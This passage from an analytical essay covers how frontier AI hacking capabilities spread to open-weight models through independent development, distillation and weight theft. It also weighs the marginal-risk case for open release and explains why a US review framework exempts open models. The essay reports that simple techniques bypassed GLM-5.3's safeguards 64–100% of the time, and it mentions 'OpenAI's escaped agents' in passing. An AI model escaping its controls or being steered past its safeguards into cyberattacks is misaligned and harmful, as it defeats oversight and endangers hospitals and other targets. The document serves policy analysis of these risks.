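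In September, Anthropic's own researchers wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights in August, between four and five months after Glasswing began. Barry's measurement suggests that this is too early a date for the window's closing. If he counted from GLM-5.3's release, the model had reached only the level that closed models had at the start of the year, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model.

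A more cautious answer is to count until November, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. By that count, defenders had about seven months instead of 63 days. At May's pace, maintainers would have patched about 350 serious flaws in that time, or 9% of the estimated 3,870.

### How a capability spreads

Independent development is the hardest route to close, because a developer can restrict its own model but can't stop a competitor from building another. OpenAI and Z.ai both built capable cyber models without needing access to Mythos Preview. Within about two months of Glasswing's launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 much of its skill by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly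 as good at hacking* (2026).

Distillation depends more directly on access, since it requires a stronger model's answers. Vetting reduces the number of accounts that can collect answers, and filters withhold the most dangerous ones. But restricting the most capable cyber model would do little to stop a developer from distilling general programming skill from an ordinary public model and then adding its own training in hacking.

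On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

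If the US official is right, better protection against distillation could lengthen the window by months. If distillation is one factor among several, it would add less time, because the other methods would still work.

People also disagree about how good distilled models are. A White House memorandum in April said that models built through unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample. Distillation may therefore give developers a starting point to improve on.

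Theft of the weights would end containment immediately, even if other developers were still months from catching up. Restricting the number of customers does not prevent theft, since an employee or an intruder could take them without being a customer.

Attackers can also buy or borrow access from an approved user. That harm is easier to limit, because the developer can close the account and large-scale use risks attracting attention. But with an open-weight model, nobody sees the requests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals will benefit most from capable AI they can run privately, because it can help with many parts of their work.

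### The case for open weights

Supporters of open release start from a fair question: how much worse does a release make things? Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called this the marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who warns about open models to take six steps:

- identify the specific threat
- describe the risk that already exists without open models
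- describe the defences that already exist
- show how much open models add to the risk
- consider how easily people could defend against the addition
- state the assumptions and uncertainties

For example, the harm an open model adds by writing convincing scam emails depends on how many more people fall for scams because of it. Showing that the model can write such emails is not enough, because criminals already write them and spam filters already catch many of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to estimate this increase in harm for most kinds of misuse.

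Alex Stamos used the same reasoning in June, when he found no risks in research on Fable beyond those in other public models. If those models are equally dangerous, restricting one inconveniences defenders without gaining them time.

Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service can't easily match, such as privacy and a model that doesn't change without notice. In its July analysis, which is mostly a warning, AISI also notes that organisations can adapt the model to their own work and that some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights. Open models are often cheaper too. AISI spent about $85 on one long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

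Defenders have already used these advantages. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai wanted advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, not just a few companies. Many of these developers and teams would struggle to get Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest tools.

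### Problems with the case for openness

The marginal-risk test is good, but its result depends on what we compare a new model with. A hosted model that usually refuses to help with attacks is not equivalent to a downloadable one that usually agrees, even if they are equally skilled. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. But AISI similarly found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the cyber tasks it was given. Each successful attack cost about $42.

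Small steps can also add up. In an invented example, an attack on a hospital has a 10% chance of success, and each new open model raises this by two percentage points. After ten releases the chance is 30%, even though every developer could truthfully say that its release added little to what was already available. A regulator who looks only at the latest release would miss this, so it helps to also compare each model with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

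Attackers may also benefit sooner than defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called Delangue's argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The patching figures support him on this point. A defender has to find the flaw, check it, write a patch and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched computer.

The case for openness is therefore strongest for models that add little to what people can already download, and weakest for the first open model at a new level of hacking skill. GLM-5.3 was such a model when it came out. Z.ai recognised the problem and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. It then released them under a licence with very few conditions, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Anthropic estimates that patching one serious flaw takes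 two weeks. The delay was long enough for partners to fix the most urgent problems they already knew about, but not to find and repair thousands.

### Why the US framework leaves open models out

The White House's unpublished AI framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. It explicitly places no restrictions on open models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The practical reason is that the framework works by giving the government and trusted partners a head start, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

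The framework also depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, which matters much less to a developer in Beijing. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also saw a political motive, and thought the administration was more afraid of a few companies controlling closed AI than of competition from China.

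These reasons explain why the framework can't recall an open model, but they don't justify exempting an American developer from review before it publishes the weights, which is the last time a review could make a difference. Developers of closed models also have reason to complain about the exemption, since they may have to delay a model while a competitor releases a similar one to everyone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a boost.

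The US government has considered other measures against Chinese models. It could allow American companies to host them only if the companies guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. It could put the developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, or it could advise people not to use the models. These measures might protect a bank from a model with a hidden weakness, but they would do little to stop criminals, who can download a copy from another country and have no reason to obey the rules. They could also take a useful tool away from defenders like those at Hugging Face.

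The US government can therefore influence how long American models stay ahead, but developers elsewhere largely decide when the same abilities become widely available. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Two of those closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could finish. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models may have only months to use that advantage. Thousands of the flaws Anthropic reported in 2026 still have no patch.
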